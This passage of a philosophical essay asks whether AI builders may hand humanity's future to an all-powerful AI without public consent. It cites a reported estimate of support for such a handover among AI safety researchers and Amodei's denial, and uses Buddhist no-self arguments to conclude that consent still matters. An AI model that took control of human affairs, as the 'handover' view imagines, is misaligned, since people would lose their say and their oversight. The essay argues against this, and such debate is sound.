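This is already a practical question. In an interview that Qureshi summarises for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the guest argues that because so few people can build the most advanced AI, their personal beliefs may determine decisions that affect all of civilisation. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports giving an all-powerful AI ultimate control over humanity's future, and says that the general public strongly opposes this. Amodei, who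 runs the AI company Anthropic, has denied that he or the company supports it, but Williams is not convinced.

Humans could give up control to AI without dying out, and live on under its rule. A person who cannot stop herself from ageing can still vote, refuse an operation or choose her work, and she has good reason to object if somebody takes these powers away. She keeps that reason even if, as the Buddha argued, people don't fully control their own bodies and thoughts, though his argument may make it seem that no-self makes giving up control easier to accept.

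Siderits's Buddhists would say that an AI company still needs people's consent even if there are no selves, because consent, like promising, is a convention worth keeping. If the lack of selves did make the public's consent unnecessary, it would also remove the founders' authority, so they could not claim a special right to choose the successor. Torres quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, imagining how he would feel if he were not involved in building AI: "Why do these fuckers get to decide what happens to me?" A person can ask that question without believing that "me" refers to a lasting self.
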